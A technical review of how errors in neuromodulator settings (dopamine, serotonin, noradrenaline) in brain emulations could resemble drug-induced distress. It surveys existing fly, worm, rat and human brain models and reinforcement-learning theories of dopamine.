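# Wrongly set neuromodulators in brain emulations: what drug-induced distress suggests about the risk

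## What a brain emulation is, and what neuromodulators do in it

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The usual plan is to scan a particular brain, build software from the scan, and run it. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), by September 2025 models of worms and fruit flies could reproduce a few behaviours, while work on mice and humans had not gone beyond proofs of concept.

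Anyone who runs a brain emulation must give a value to every quantity in it. Some of those quantities describe neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline that change how large numbers of neurons respond to their other inputs. Drugs and drug withdrawal change the same quantities in people, some of whom report agitation, dread or a loss of pleasure. If an emulation can feel anything, a wrong value for dopamine might put it in a comparable state, possibly without anyone intending it or noticing.

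### Emulation, simulation and the numbers in between

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew the line between emulation and simulation in their 2008 Whole Brain Emulation roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal dynamics that produce them. In their formal version, a system has a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and an output function g:

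x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rule F and output function G, simulates the original if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the match does not come merely from a convenient choice of G. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

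Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, separate from whether a model counts as an emulation. A model with the wrong amount of dopamine can therefore be an emulation, but a less faithful one. The 2008 roadmap allows for small errors. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy will match its original for long, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard on which errors in the model stay below the brain's own noise. A dopamine level persistently several times too high would hardly meet that standard. Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that builders need little understanding of the whole brain, only a database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. If so, a team could run an emulation without knowing how a given dopamine level affects its mood.

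Much of the database would come from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that researchers have used electron microscopy to map the synapses of all 302 of the roundworm's neurons. Yet the physical wiring does not predict how the worm's nervous system works as a whole, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*. One reason is that electron microscope images show very little about which transmitters a neuron releases or which receptors the receiving cell has.

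Builders must measure, fit or guess the numbers that the map leaves out, which are called parameters. Fitting often can't settle their values, because more than one set can match the same recordings of brain activity. Most current models avoid the problem by leaving neuromodulation out. Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a different shortcut in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. Their fictional emulation, Emma, starts with many parameters set to the average of thousands of scanned brains, and her processing is at first so disordered that it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires.

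### Synapses and diffusing signals

At a fast synapse, a neuron releases transmitter at a spot facing the next cell's receptors, across a gap of tens of nanometres. The signal arrives within about a millisecond and stays between the two cells. Neuromodulators mostly work by volume transmission, which Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024) review in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*. The chemical leaves swellings along the axon, spreads through the fluid between cells, and acts on any nearby cell with a suitable receptor. Most of these receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than directly opening an electrical channel. Only about 1% of the swellings on dopamine axons have a synapse-like contact, so a map of synapses omits nearly the whole route by which dopamine acts.

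Neuroscientists distinguish tonic signalling, the slowly varying background level of a neuromodulator, from phasic signalling, its brief bursts and dips. Dopamine neurons fire at 0.2 to 10 spikes per second in the tonic mode and above 10 per second in bursts. Rodent studies put tonic dopamine in the nanomolar range and phasic dopamine as high as the micromolar range, a thousand times higher, though *Dopamine, Immunity, and Disease* notes that the levels in humans are still largely unclear. Özçete and colleagues dispute that the background level is steady. They think older instruments recorded a steady level because they sampled too slowly and averaged many tiny, brief peaks together.

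### Dopamine from synthesis to feedback

Ejdrup, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum*, simulated a cube of mouse striatum, a deep brain region dense with dopamine axons. The cube was 100 micrometres wide and had about 40,000 dopamine release sites, which gives a fair idea of how many numbers are involved.

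Inside the neuron, one enzyme turns the amino acid tyrosine into L-DOPA, another turns L-DOPA into dopamine, and a transporter loads the dopamine into vesicles. A full model would need rates for all these steps. Ejdrup and colleagues instead use a single number, 3,000 molecules released per vesicle. Published figures range from 1,000 to 30,000.

Dopamine release depends on how often the neuron fires (4 times a second at rest in the model), the chance that a spike empties a vesicle at a given site (6%), and the density of active sites (one per 25 cubic micrometres). Modelling how the dopamine then diffuses requires a diffusion coefficient, a correction for the winding paths between cells, and the share of tissue volume that is fluid between cells (21%).

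Dopamine then binds to its receptors, which in the striatum are mainly of two types, D1 and D2. For each type, the model needs an affinity (the dopamine concentration at which half the receptors are occupied) and the rate at which dopamine unbinds. In the model, D1 receptors are half occupied at 1,000 nanomolar and D2 receptors at 7 nanomolar. Occupancy here means the share of a receptor type that is bound to dopamine, whereas in drug studies it means the share bound to a drug. Dopamine unbinds quickly from D1 receptors, and their occupancy follows a burst with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. It unbinds so slowly from D2 receptors that a second without firing lowers their occupancy only from about 0.55 to 0.45.

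Reuptake clears the dopamine away. A protein called the dopamine transporter pumps it back into the axons at a rate of Vmax × C / (Km + C), where C is the concentration, Vmax the maximum rate, and Km the concentration at which the pump runs at half speed. Ignore the differences from place to place, call the rate of release r, and set release equal to uptake. The background level is then

C = Km × r / (Vmax − r)

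With the model's values for the upper (dorsal) striatum, r is about 0.23 micromolar per second. Vmax is 6 micromolar per second and Km is 210 nanomolar, so C is about 8 nanomolar, close to the average of roughly 10 nanomolar in the full simulation. In the lower (ventral) striatum, where Vmax is only 2 micromolar per second, the same calculation gives a C of about 24 nanomolar.

Reuptake matters so much because, under the formula, the background level climbs more steeply as release nears the pump's maximum. When Ejdrup and colleagues varied Vmax by 50% either way, the background level shifted by 11 nanomolar in the dorsal striatum and by 38 in the ventral. A modeller who used the same reuptake figure for both regions would get at least one of them wrong.

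Occupancy also depends on the receptors' affinity for dopamine. If half of D2 receptors are occupied at 7 nanomolar, a little over half are occupied at 8. Older measurements put the half-occupancy point near 25 nanomolar, in which case 8 nanomolar would occupy only about a quarter. Özçete and colleagues doubt both values. They point to experiments in brain slices in which D2 receptors responded only to a brief pulse of around 100 micromolar, which would make the local peaks in dopamine matter far more than the background level.

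The last step is feedback. Dopamine axons carry D2 receptors called autoreceptors, and when dopamine binds to them the axon releases less. A model needs the number of autoreceptors, their binding and unbinding rates, and how strongly they reduce release. Reported rates for D2 binding differ by up to a hundredfold between experiments, according to *A mathematical model for the role of dopamine-D2 self-regulation*. Not every detail of the feedback will matter, though. *A mechanistic model of ADHD as resulting from dopamine phasic/tonic imbalance* tested the effect of letting only part of each dopamine burst reach the autoreceptors, and found no significant change. The basic equation of Ejdrup and colleagues has terms for release, uptake and diffusion but none for autoreceptors, which is reasonable for their question but would be a gap in an emulation.

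### Serotonin and noradrenaline

Serotonin and noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) follow the same broad course as dopamine, but modellers know less about nearly every step. Most serotonin neurons have their cell bodies in the raphe nuclei of the brainstem, and most noradrenaline neurons have theirs in the locus coeruleus. Both send axons throughout the brain. Neurons make serotonin from a different amino acid, tryptophan, and make noradrenaline from dopamine in one chemical step. Each transmitter has its own reuptake transporter. Because these axons lie further apart than dopamine axons do in the striatum, the transmitter meets fewer transporters, and reuptake may shape the signal less.

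The variety of receptors adds to the work of building an emulation. Serotonin has 14 receptor subtypes and noradrenaline has 9. Some excite the cell and others inhibit it, and one serotonin receptor, 5-HT3, is a fast ion channel like those at ordinary synapses. The positions of axons and receptors also match only loosely. In one region of cortex, the average distance from a serotonin release swelling to a 2A receptor is about 8 micrometres. How the release sites are spread along these axons is still largely unknown.

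### Five kinds of error

With so many numbers to supply, a model can go wrong in several distinct ways.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error | The model lacks the neuromodulator's effect | The neurons have synapses but no dopamine receptors |
| Level error | The amount is too high or too low | Each vesicle releases 6,000 molecules where the real one releases 3,000, and background dopamine roughly doubles |
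| Gain error | The response to a given amount is too strong or too weak | The cells carry twice as many D2 receptors as the real ones |
| Feedback error | The mechanisms that keep the neuromodulator in range are missing or wrong | Without autoreceptors, nothing curbs release when dopamine runs high |
| Mismatch error | Level and receptor sensitivity are each plausible but do not belong together | The dopamine level comes from one brain and the receptor numbers from another that had adapted to far more dopamine |

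If the builders fit the synapses to recordings from a healthy animal, an emulation with an omission error may still behave as though dopamine were stuck near its normal level, because the fitted values will absorb some of dopamine's usual effect. Level and gain errors can cancel out, because steady receptor occupancy depends only on the ratio of concentration to dissociation constant, so doubling both leaves occupancy unchanged. A mismatch error, which Emma's averaged parameters could easily produce, is hard to detect because each value looks plausible on its own.

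Most of these errors have a rough counterpart in pharmacology. A drug that blocks receptors acts like a gain error, and a drug that empties the vesicles acts like a level error. A drug that blocks reuptake disables part of the feedback. Ejdrup and colleagues represented one such drug, cocaine, in their model by raising Km. Stopping a drug after the brain has adapted to it leaves a mismatch.

### From drug effects to emulations

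This report uses three terms for the resulting states. Dysphoria is an unpleasant mood, such as unease, irritability, dejection or dread. Akathisia is inner restlessness with an urge to move, and it is often very distressing. Anhedonia is reduced pleasure or interest in rewards, and a person can have it without feeling dread.

The analogy between the drugged person and the emulation can be written out as an argument:

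Premise 1 (empirical): A drug changes some quantity Q in a person's brain.

Premise 2 (empirical): The change in Q, and not some other effect of the drug, causes distress, which the person reports.

Premise 3 (empirical): An emulation has Q at the same altered value and reproduces the dynamics through which Q affects the person's state.

Premise 4 (philosophical): An emulation that reproduces those dynamics can feel, and feels what the original would feel.

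Conclusion: The emulation is in a similar state of distress.

Premise 2 is hard to establish because few drugs change only one quantity. Cocaine blocks the dopamine transporter, but it also rearranges the transporters in the cell membrane and blocks the reuptake of serotonin and noradrenaline. Premise 3 requires an emulation that gets Q wrong but gets most of what Q acts on right. A very crude model may not meet this requirement, and then we could infer little about it from the drug evidence either way. It is not known which biological details a model must include to meet the requirement, and Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the field's central unsolved problems. The argument also doesn't estimate how likely builders are to set Q so badly.

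Premise 4 differs in that experiments on people cannot test it. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a way to act without settling it: suppose that an emulation may have whatever mental life its original has, and care for it on that basis (reported in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). The principle is a guide to acting under uncertainty, not a claim that emulations feel. Sandberg also proposed practical precautions for modellers, and he considered faulty emulations as well as perfect ones. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of."

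Others hold that no simulation feels anything, however exact, because computing what a brain does does not reproduce the physical processes that give rise to experience. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum for a related worry, that consciousness may depend on specific neural hardware and the interaction between its electrical and chemical signals. Defenders of emulation reply, as in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), that a system can be a simulation from the outside and still have the internal causal organisation that matters for consciousness. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, the median probability that computer systems could in principle have subjective experience was 90%, though some respondents raised the possibility that experience needs a biological substrate. If it does,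 a wrong dopamine value in an emulation is a scientific error but does not harm the emulation.

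## How existing brain models set dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline

Most published brain models have no dopamine level to set, because their builders leave neuromodulators out or treat them as ordinary fast transmitters. The few builders who go further have to borrow numbers from other brain regions and other species. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on a scale from no neuromodulation, through a single modulator and then several interacting ones, to interacting systems with feedback. They find that models still largely omit neuromodulation. How a model omits or approximates dopamine determines which of the five errors can occur in it.

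### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best-known model of a whole brain is of the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a connectome of 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has received from other neurons. The voltage responds over a time T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. A spike in neuron j then changes the input to neuron i, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, by

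w = (synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The last number is the model's only free parameter. The team chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a feeding motor neuron, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the connectome or from earlier work on flies.

Each neuron gets +1 or −1 depending on which transmitter it probably uses. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate get −1. Neurons that release acetylcholine get +1, as do those that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (which has many of noradrenaline's functions in insects). The dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons make up about 7% of the fly's neurons, or nearly 9,000 in a model of this size.

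This model therefore treats dopamine neurons the same way as acetylcholine neurons. They always excite their targets, whereas real dopamine excites some cells and inhibits others, depending on the receptor. They affect only the cells with which they have synapses. They also provide no tonic signal, because every neuron in the model stays silent until something drives it. Their effect is brief, with less than 1% of the input remaining after 25 milliseconds. In the mouse model described earlier, most of dopamine's occupancy of D2 receptors lasted through a full second without firing.

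This is an omission error, even though the fly model includes the dopamine neurons. No cell's excitability in the model depends on background dopamine, so its absence disturbs nothing. Calling this a level error, with tonic dopamine at zero, would misleadingly suggest severe depletion, in which an animal's brain still has the receptors and circuits that normally work with dopamine.

The model is still accurate. Of the 164 predictions that the team could test on real flies, 91% were right, or 84% excluding a large screen in which most cell types had no effect on feeding. Only about 5% of the 613 neurons that responded in the taste simulations used dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, so the feeding tests barely involved these neuromodulators and don't show that they hardly matter. The tests also measured reflexes, such as extending the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) towards sugar, rather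 than anything like motivation or mood.

The model wrongly predicted that silencing a cell type called Usnea would make no difference to feeding. Real flies need Usnea to start feeding on sugar. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small protein fragments that often act as neuromodulators. When they disrupted a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, it impaired feeding, as silencing the cells had. They expect the model to do badly wherever a circuit relies heavily on neuromodulation or on signals outside synapses.

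Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and the model treats it as inhibitory (−1). Changing its sign to +1 stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in the model and raised the false positive rate in the large screen from 1% to 16%. The methods section includes no similar test for dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, so it is unclear how much the results would change if some of those neurons were inhibitory.

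### Virtual flies with bodies

In March 2026, Eon Systems connected the same brain model to a separate model of the fly's visual system and to a simulated body with 87 joints (*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, 2026). The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the model's taste neurons fire, and a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain then steer, speed up or stop the body. The virtual fly walks to its food, pauses to clean dust from its antennae, and eats.

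Eon Systems says that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing". A real fly responds differently to the same taste depending on whether it is hungry, aroused or recently mated, and the company names neuromodulators among the causes. The virtual fly eats, but nothing in the model corresponds to hunger. Adding a body did not change the omission error and probably made it harder to see. The walking looks purposeful, but much of it comes from a controller that engineers trained separately to imitate real flies, and the visual signals hardly influence what the body does.

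In September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, which makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a body. People then posted videos of simulated fly brains playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and trading cryptocurrency. Some viewers were uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested the virtual fly was being tortured.

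Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program produced most of the behavior. Mineault also listed what a connectome lacks even when used properly, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

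These points don't settle whether a simulation could be conscious, and someone who thinks very simple systems have experiences could accept all of them. But they do answer the worry about drug-like distress, because a simulation that uses the same equations for dopamine neurons as for all other neurons has no dopamine system that could malfunction.

### Signals that the worm's wiring diagram misses

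Even a complete connectome can miss much of how neurons affect each other, as an experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans* showed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this experiment by Randi and colleagues (2023), who used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the activity of the others, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, because some neurons influenced others without a synapse between them. Many of the fast effects depended on dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides.

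Other groups have begun to map this chemical network. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and around 150 receptors for them, and Beets and colleagues (2023) identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Some peptides activate several receptors, and some receptors respond to several peptides. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) found that certain neurons act as hubs in the peptide network. Such maps show which cells could signal to which, but not how much peptide is released or how strong the response is. A modeller who added one would fix the omission but might set the levels and gains wrong.

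These maps mostly cover peptides rather than dopamine or serotonin, but a synapse map misses all of these chemicals for the same reason. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet accounts for neuropeptides.

BAAIWorm (2024) simulates 136 worm neurons in fine detail and places them in a virtual body that zigzags towards food. The model does not require each synapse to match the transmitter that the neuron actually uses. Instead, an optimisation procedure chose synaptic properties to reproduce activity recorded from real worms. The fitted synapses may therefore have absorbed part of the neuromodulators' effect. If so, nobody could raise or lower the model's serotonin, or check whether it was normal.

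### What researchers can measure in fish, flies, mice and people

To do better, modellers would need measurements of the neuromodulators themselves. The main tools are proteins that glow when a particular chemical binds to them. Researchers genetically engineer an animal's cells to produce these proteins. The species chapters by Zanichelli and colleagues list working sensors for dopamine and noradrenaline in larval zebrafish, for dopamine and serotonin in flies, and for all three in mice. Sensor coverage is much worse for neuropeptides. The zebrafish brain has more than 100 of them, and chemical analyses of the mouse brain have found 500 to 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

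A sensor mostly shows when a chemical rises and falls, and converting its brightness into a concentration requires a separate calibration. Researchers have very little data on how neuromodulators affect the rest of the brain in larval zebrafish, and they need larger datasets in flies. In mice, light scatters so much that microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain, above the striatum and the brainstem nuclei that supply serotonin and noradrenaline.

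For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mouse brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future. They think a mouse emulation will have to predict activity from the structure and molecules of preserved tissue. Newer scanning methods such as expansion microscopy could help with part of this problem. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve fine detail, and it keeps proteins in place. One version has located more than 20 different proteins in the same piece of mouse brain, so a future scan might count the dopamine receptors and transporters in the brain being copied.

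A structural brain scan could not measure how fast the dopamine neurons had been firing. Builders would probably take firing rates from other animals and combine them with receptor counts from the scanned brain. The two might not match, especially if the scanned animal had been under prolonged stress or on a drug. Datasets that record structure and activity in the same individual would guard against this, but they are very rare.

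Some models of the mouse brain are learned from recordings alone, without anyone setting neuromodulator levels. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the activity of visual cortex neurons while mice watched films. One part of the network takes in the animal's running speed and pupil position. Since running goes with arousal, this part may pick up some of noradrenaline's influence. That is good enough for predicting activity, but the network has no variable for noradrenaline that a person could inspect or reset.

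Human models are further behind. The largest piece of human brain scanned at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and human proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some simulations approach the size of a human brain, but they test computing hardware and use heavily simplified neurons.

### Rat cortex with three neuromodulators

*Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* (Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) adds fibres that release acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin to a detailed simulation of rat cortex. The simulation comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct rodent cortex in software. It covers part of the area that receives touch signals from the body in two-week-old rats, and contains 163,528 neurons. The paper explains where nearly every number came from, which makes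 it the best available guide to what setting a neuromodulator involves in practice.

The model's builders began by staining slices of rat brain and counting the swellings that release each chemical. They counted 2.3 times as many for acetylcholine as for serotonin. The dopamine count is less certain because the stain marks an enzyme that noradrenaline neurons also contain, so some of the fibres labelled as dopamine may be noradrenaline fibres. The model has no separate noradrenaline system.

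Earlier studies put the number of dopamine neurons that project to the touch area at about 2,651. The simulated piece is one twenty-sixth of that area, so it received 102 dopamine fibres. The same method gave 281 acetylcholine fibres and 53 serotonin fibres. The method assumes that each chemical comes from a single source deep in the brain and spreads evenly over the touch area. Colangelo and colleagues call the results reasonable but say they rest on unproven assumptions.

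When a fibre fires, it opens an extra electrical pathway, or conductance, in each cell that it reaches. The resulting current is

I = g × (V − E)

where V is the cell's voltage and g is the size of the conductance. E is the voltage towards which the current pulls the cell. The team set E to 0 millivolts where they wanted a neuromodulator to excite a cell and to −80 where they wanted it to inhibit. Dopamine, for example, excites the large pyramidal cells in the deep layers of the cortex and inhibits those in the upper layers. Its effect fades with a time constant of 220 milliseconds if release is synaptic and 400 if it is diffuse, which is 40 to 80 times slower than in the fly model.

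The sizes of these conductances look less like measurements of dopamine, because the published parameters give dopamine and acetylcholine exactly the same peak conductance on pyramidal cells, 0.31 nanosiemens where they excite and 0.66 where they inhibit. Serotonin has the same 0.66 where it inhibits deep pyramidal cells. The settings for how each connection weakens and recovers with repeated use are nearly identical too. The team took their framework from ordinary synapses within the cortex and assumed that neuromodulator connections behave similarly. The strength of dopamine's effect is therefore largely a default value, which exposes the model to gain errors.

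Even whether dopamine should excite or inhibit a given cell type is uncertain. For lack of better data, the team relied mostly on experiments in which researchers bathed slices of prefrontal cortex, a different region, in dopamine or similar drugs. Several used concentrations of 30 to 100 micromolar, thousands of times the usual estimates of the background level. Some of the experiments found that dopamine excites upper-layer pyramidal cells, and others found that it inhibits them. Where the literature reported no effect on a cell type, the model includes none, which adds small errors of omission to the uncertain gains.

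The team then built two versions of each system, because researchers still debate how these chemicals travel. In the synaptic version, a release site affects only the stretch of neuron on which it sits. In the diffuse version, it affects everything within a sphere, with full strength at the centre and a tenth of that at the edge. The radius is 5 micrometres for acetylcholine, 2 for dopamine and 3 for serotonin. One dopamine fibre influences an average of 521 neurons in the synaptic version and 4,378 in the diffuse one. The spheres may still be too small, since the average distance between serotonin release sites and 2A receptors, as noted earlier, is 8 micrometres, well beyond the model's 3-micrometre radius.

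For the test, the team put the network into a slow rhythm of about 2 cycles per second, as in deep sleep, and drove the fibres at 20 spikes per second for two seconds. All three chemicals broke up the slow rhythm, and the table gives the fall in its power.

| Chemical | Synaptic release, all fibres | Diffuse release, 10% of fibres | Diffuse release, 90% of fibres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 68% | 78% | 99% |
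| Dopamine | 49% | 50% | 68% |
| Serotonin | 87% | 99% | 97% |

(The paper's discussion gives 30% rather than 49% for synaptic dopamine.) Serotonin also produced a new, faster rhythm of about 5 to 8 cycles per second. Colangelo and colleagues attribute this to serotonin inhibiting deep pyramidal cells in the model while exciting inhibitory cells nearer the surface. They present it as a prediction for others to test.

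In the dopamine row, diffuse release from a tenth of the fibres has about the same effect as synaptic release from all of them, so a modeller who chose the wrong mode of release could make as large an error as one who misjudged the number of active fibres tenfold. For acetylcholine, recordings from animals favour synaptic release or weak diffusion. The team knew of no recordings from this part of the brain that could show which mode is right for dopamine or serotonin.

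The stimulus also limits what we can infer about mood from the results. Dopamine neurons reach 20 spikes per second only in brief bursts, so two seconds is a very long burst. Taking a drug for weeks, or running a whole simulation with a wrong parameter, is closer to a lasting change in the tonic dopamine level. The rat model can't represent that change directly because it has no dopamine concentration, and a spike in a fibre directly produces a current in a cell.

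For lack of data, the team also left out receptor subtypes, the chemical reactions that follow receptor activation, the effects of neuromodulators on the release of other transmitters, the interactions among the three systems, and the autoreceptors that restrain release. Other modellers have represented dopamine more directly in prefrontal cortex, by changing the sodium, potassium and calcium channels that D1 and D2 receptors act on. Comparable measurements don't exist for the touch area. Leaving out the autoreceptors gives the rat model a deliberate feedback error. This is harmless in a four-second simulation, but in an emulation meant to run for days, nothing would pull a drifting signal back into range.

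### Human models that use receptor maps

Models of the whole human brain take a coarser approach. They represent each region as a pool of excitatory neurons and a pool of inhibitory ones, and connect the regions according to brain scans. Deco and colleagues (2018) added serotonin to such a model in *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects of LSD*. They used a map of how densely each region is supplied with 2A receptors, on which LSD acts. In simplified form, the firing rate of the excitatory pool in region n is

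r_n = H[(1 + s × R_n) × (I_n − I_0)]

Here I_n is the input to the region, I_0 is a threshold, H is a fixed curve that turns input into firing, and R_n is the receptor density. The term in the first pair of round brackets is the gain. With s at zero, every region responds in the standard way. As s rises, firing increases more steeply with input in regions with many 2A receptors, while regions with few are hardly affected.

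The modellers first set s to zero and adjust the overall strength of the connections between regions until the simulated activity resembles scans of people who took a placebo. They then keep that strength fixed and vary s until the activity resembles scans of the same people on LSD. In both steps, they compare how the pattern of correlations between regions shifts over time.

The value of s is therefore whichever one makes one summary of the scans fit best, not a dose or a receptor occupancy. Setting s to zero represents the placebo brain with its normal level of serotonin, because the other parameters already include the effect of that level. A model like this can represent a departure from the average volunteer, but it can't show whether a particular person's serotonin was normal to begin with.

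Kringelbach and colleagues (2020) modelled the effects of psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, in *Dynamic coupling of whole-brain neuronal and neurotransmitter systems*. Each region in their model has a serotonin level, which rises when the raphe nuclei fire and falls through reuptake, according to the same kind of formula that gave the background dopamine level in the striatum. Two fitted numbers set how strongly serotonin acts on the excitatory and inhibitory pools. This version can have an error in the serotonin level as well as a gain error, and the fitting may let the two cancel out.

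### From a setting to a state

The models are fairly easy to sort by what is absent, borrowed or fitted, and an outside reviewer could sort a future emulation the same way if its builders published their parameters as fully as Colangelo and colleagues did. The reviewer could learn that the serotonin conductance is a default value, or that no autoreceptors restrain the dopamine neurons. It would be harder to tell whether the result would be unpleasant, because these models output spike times, rhythms and correlations between regions, none of which measures mood. An 87% fall in slow-wave power could accompany calm wakefulness or panic. Inferring a probable state from a wrong setting requires an account of what the brain uses each neuromodulator for.

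## What computational theories predict when a neuromodulator is wrongly set

Most theories of what neuromodulators do come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system learns which actions to take from reward and punishment. Each theory matches a chemical to a quantity in an equation, so an error in the chemical becomes an error in that quantity. *Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, summarises a theory Kenji Doya proposed in 2002. In his theory, dopamine signals the error in predicted reward, serotonin sets how much future rewards count, noradrenaline sets how consistently the system chooses the option that looks best, and acetylcholine sets the speed of learning.

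However, *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia et al., 2025) describes a "many-to-one" mapping in the brain, in which several neuromodulators contribute to the same task. Each prediction below therefore concerns one influence on behaviour, with the others held fixed.

### Dopamine and learned values

The reward prediction error is

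δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the system has just received, and V(s) is the value of the situation it has just left, meaning the total future reward it expected from there. V(s′) is the value of the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The system adds a small fraction of δ to V(s), which raises V(s) when events have gone better than expected (δ is positive) and lowers it when they have gone worse (δ is negative). Recordings from monkeys suggest that dopamine neurons signal δ, firing in bursts when it is positive and pausing when it is negative.

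Suppose that an emulation's background dopamine sits slightly below the level that its synapses treat as "no surprise". Every prediction error then arrives with a constant b subtracted from it. The values stop changing only when the signal averages zero, which now requires

V(s) = r − b + γV(s′)

The system learns the values it would have learned if the reward at every step had been lower by b. With a constant reward r, the values settle at (r − b)/(1 − γ) instead of r/(1 − γ). If r = 1, b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the value falls from 10 to 8. If γ = 0.99, it falls from 100 to 80, because a system that looks further ahead adds up more of the errors. If r is only 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the value falls from 1 to −1, and the system treats a mildly rewarding life as a net loss.

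The values fall gradually. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, they take about 69 steps to fall halfway, so a short test run could miss most of the change. Once they have settled, the dopamine signal averages zero again, because ordinary events now turn out better than predicted and this cancels the offset. Behaviour may not reveal the error either. All the values have fallen by the same amount, so their ranking is unchanged and the system makes the same choices as before, unless it has the option of stopping.

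This example is a mismatch between the dopamine level and the synapses' zero point. A living brain might adjust its zero point, and so might an emulation with working feedback. Errors in gain, which change the size of dopamine bursts or pauses, have different effects. If bursts and pauses both shrink by half, the system learns more slowly but reaches the same values. If only the bursts shrink by half, it becomes pessimistic and learns a value of 1/3 for a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, instead of the correct 1/2.

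### Tonic dopamine and the pace of action

Prediction errors help to explain which action an animal chooses, but not how fast it acts. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, addressed this by having a simulated rat choose a delay τ as well as an action. Acting quickly takes effort, which costs C/τ. Acting slowly postpones every later reward, which costs r̄τ, where r̄ is the average reward per second. The total is

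C/τ + r̄τ

and it is smallest when

τ* = √(C/r̄)

Niv and colleagues propose that tonic dopamine carries r̄, probably in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the lower striatum.

If C = 4 and the true r̄ is 1, the best delay is 2 seconds, and the combined loss of effort and time is 4 per action. If the dopamine signal falls to a quarter of its proper level, the rat acts as though r̄ were 0.25, and its delay doubles to 4 seconds. Time is still worth 1 per second, so the loss rises to 4/4 + 4 = 5. A signal four times too high shortens the delay to 1 second and also raises the loss to 5, but the increase comes from effort rather than time. A fourfold error in either direction therefore adds only 25% to the loss, so an emulation with such a fault could still get through its tasks.

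The theory explains why hungry rats do everything faster, even grooming. Food is worth more to them, so they lose more reward with each second spent on anything else. To imitate dopamine depletion, Niv and colleagues cut r̄ to 40% of normal, which lengthens delays by about 58% according to the formula. The simulated rats pressed a lever less often, especially when each food pellet required many presses, as real rats do after losing dopamine in the accumbens. When pellets were easy to earn, the slowing hardly showed, because the rats spent most of the session eating.

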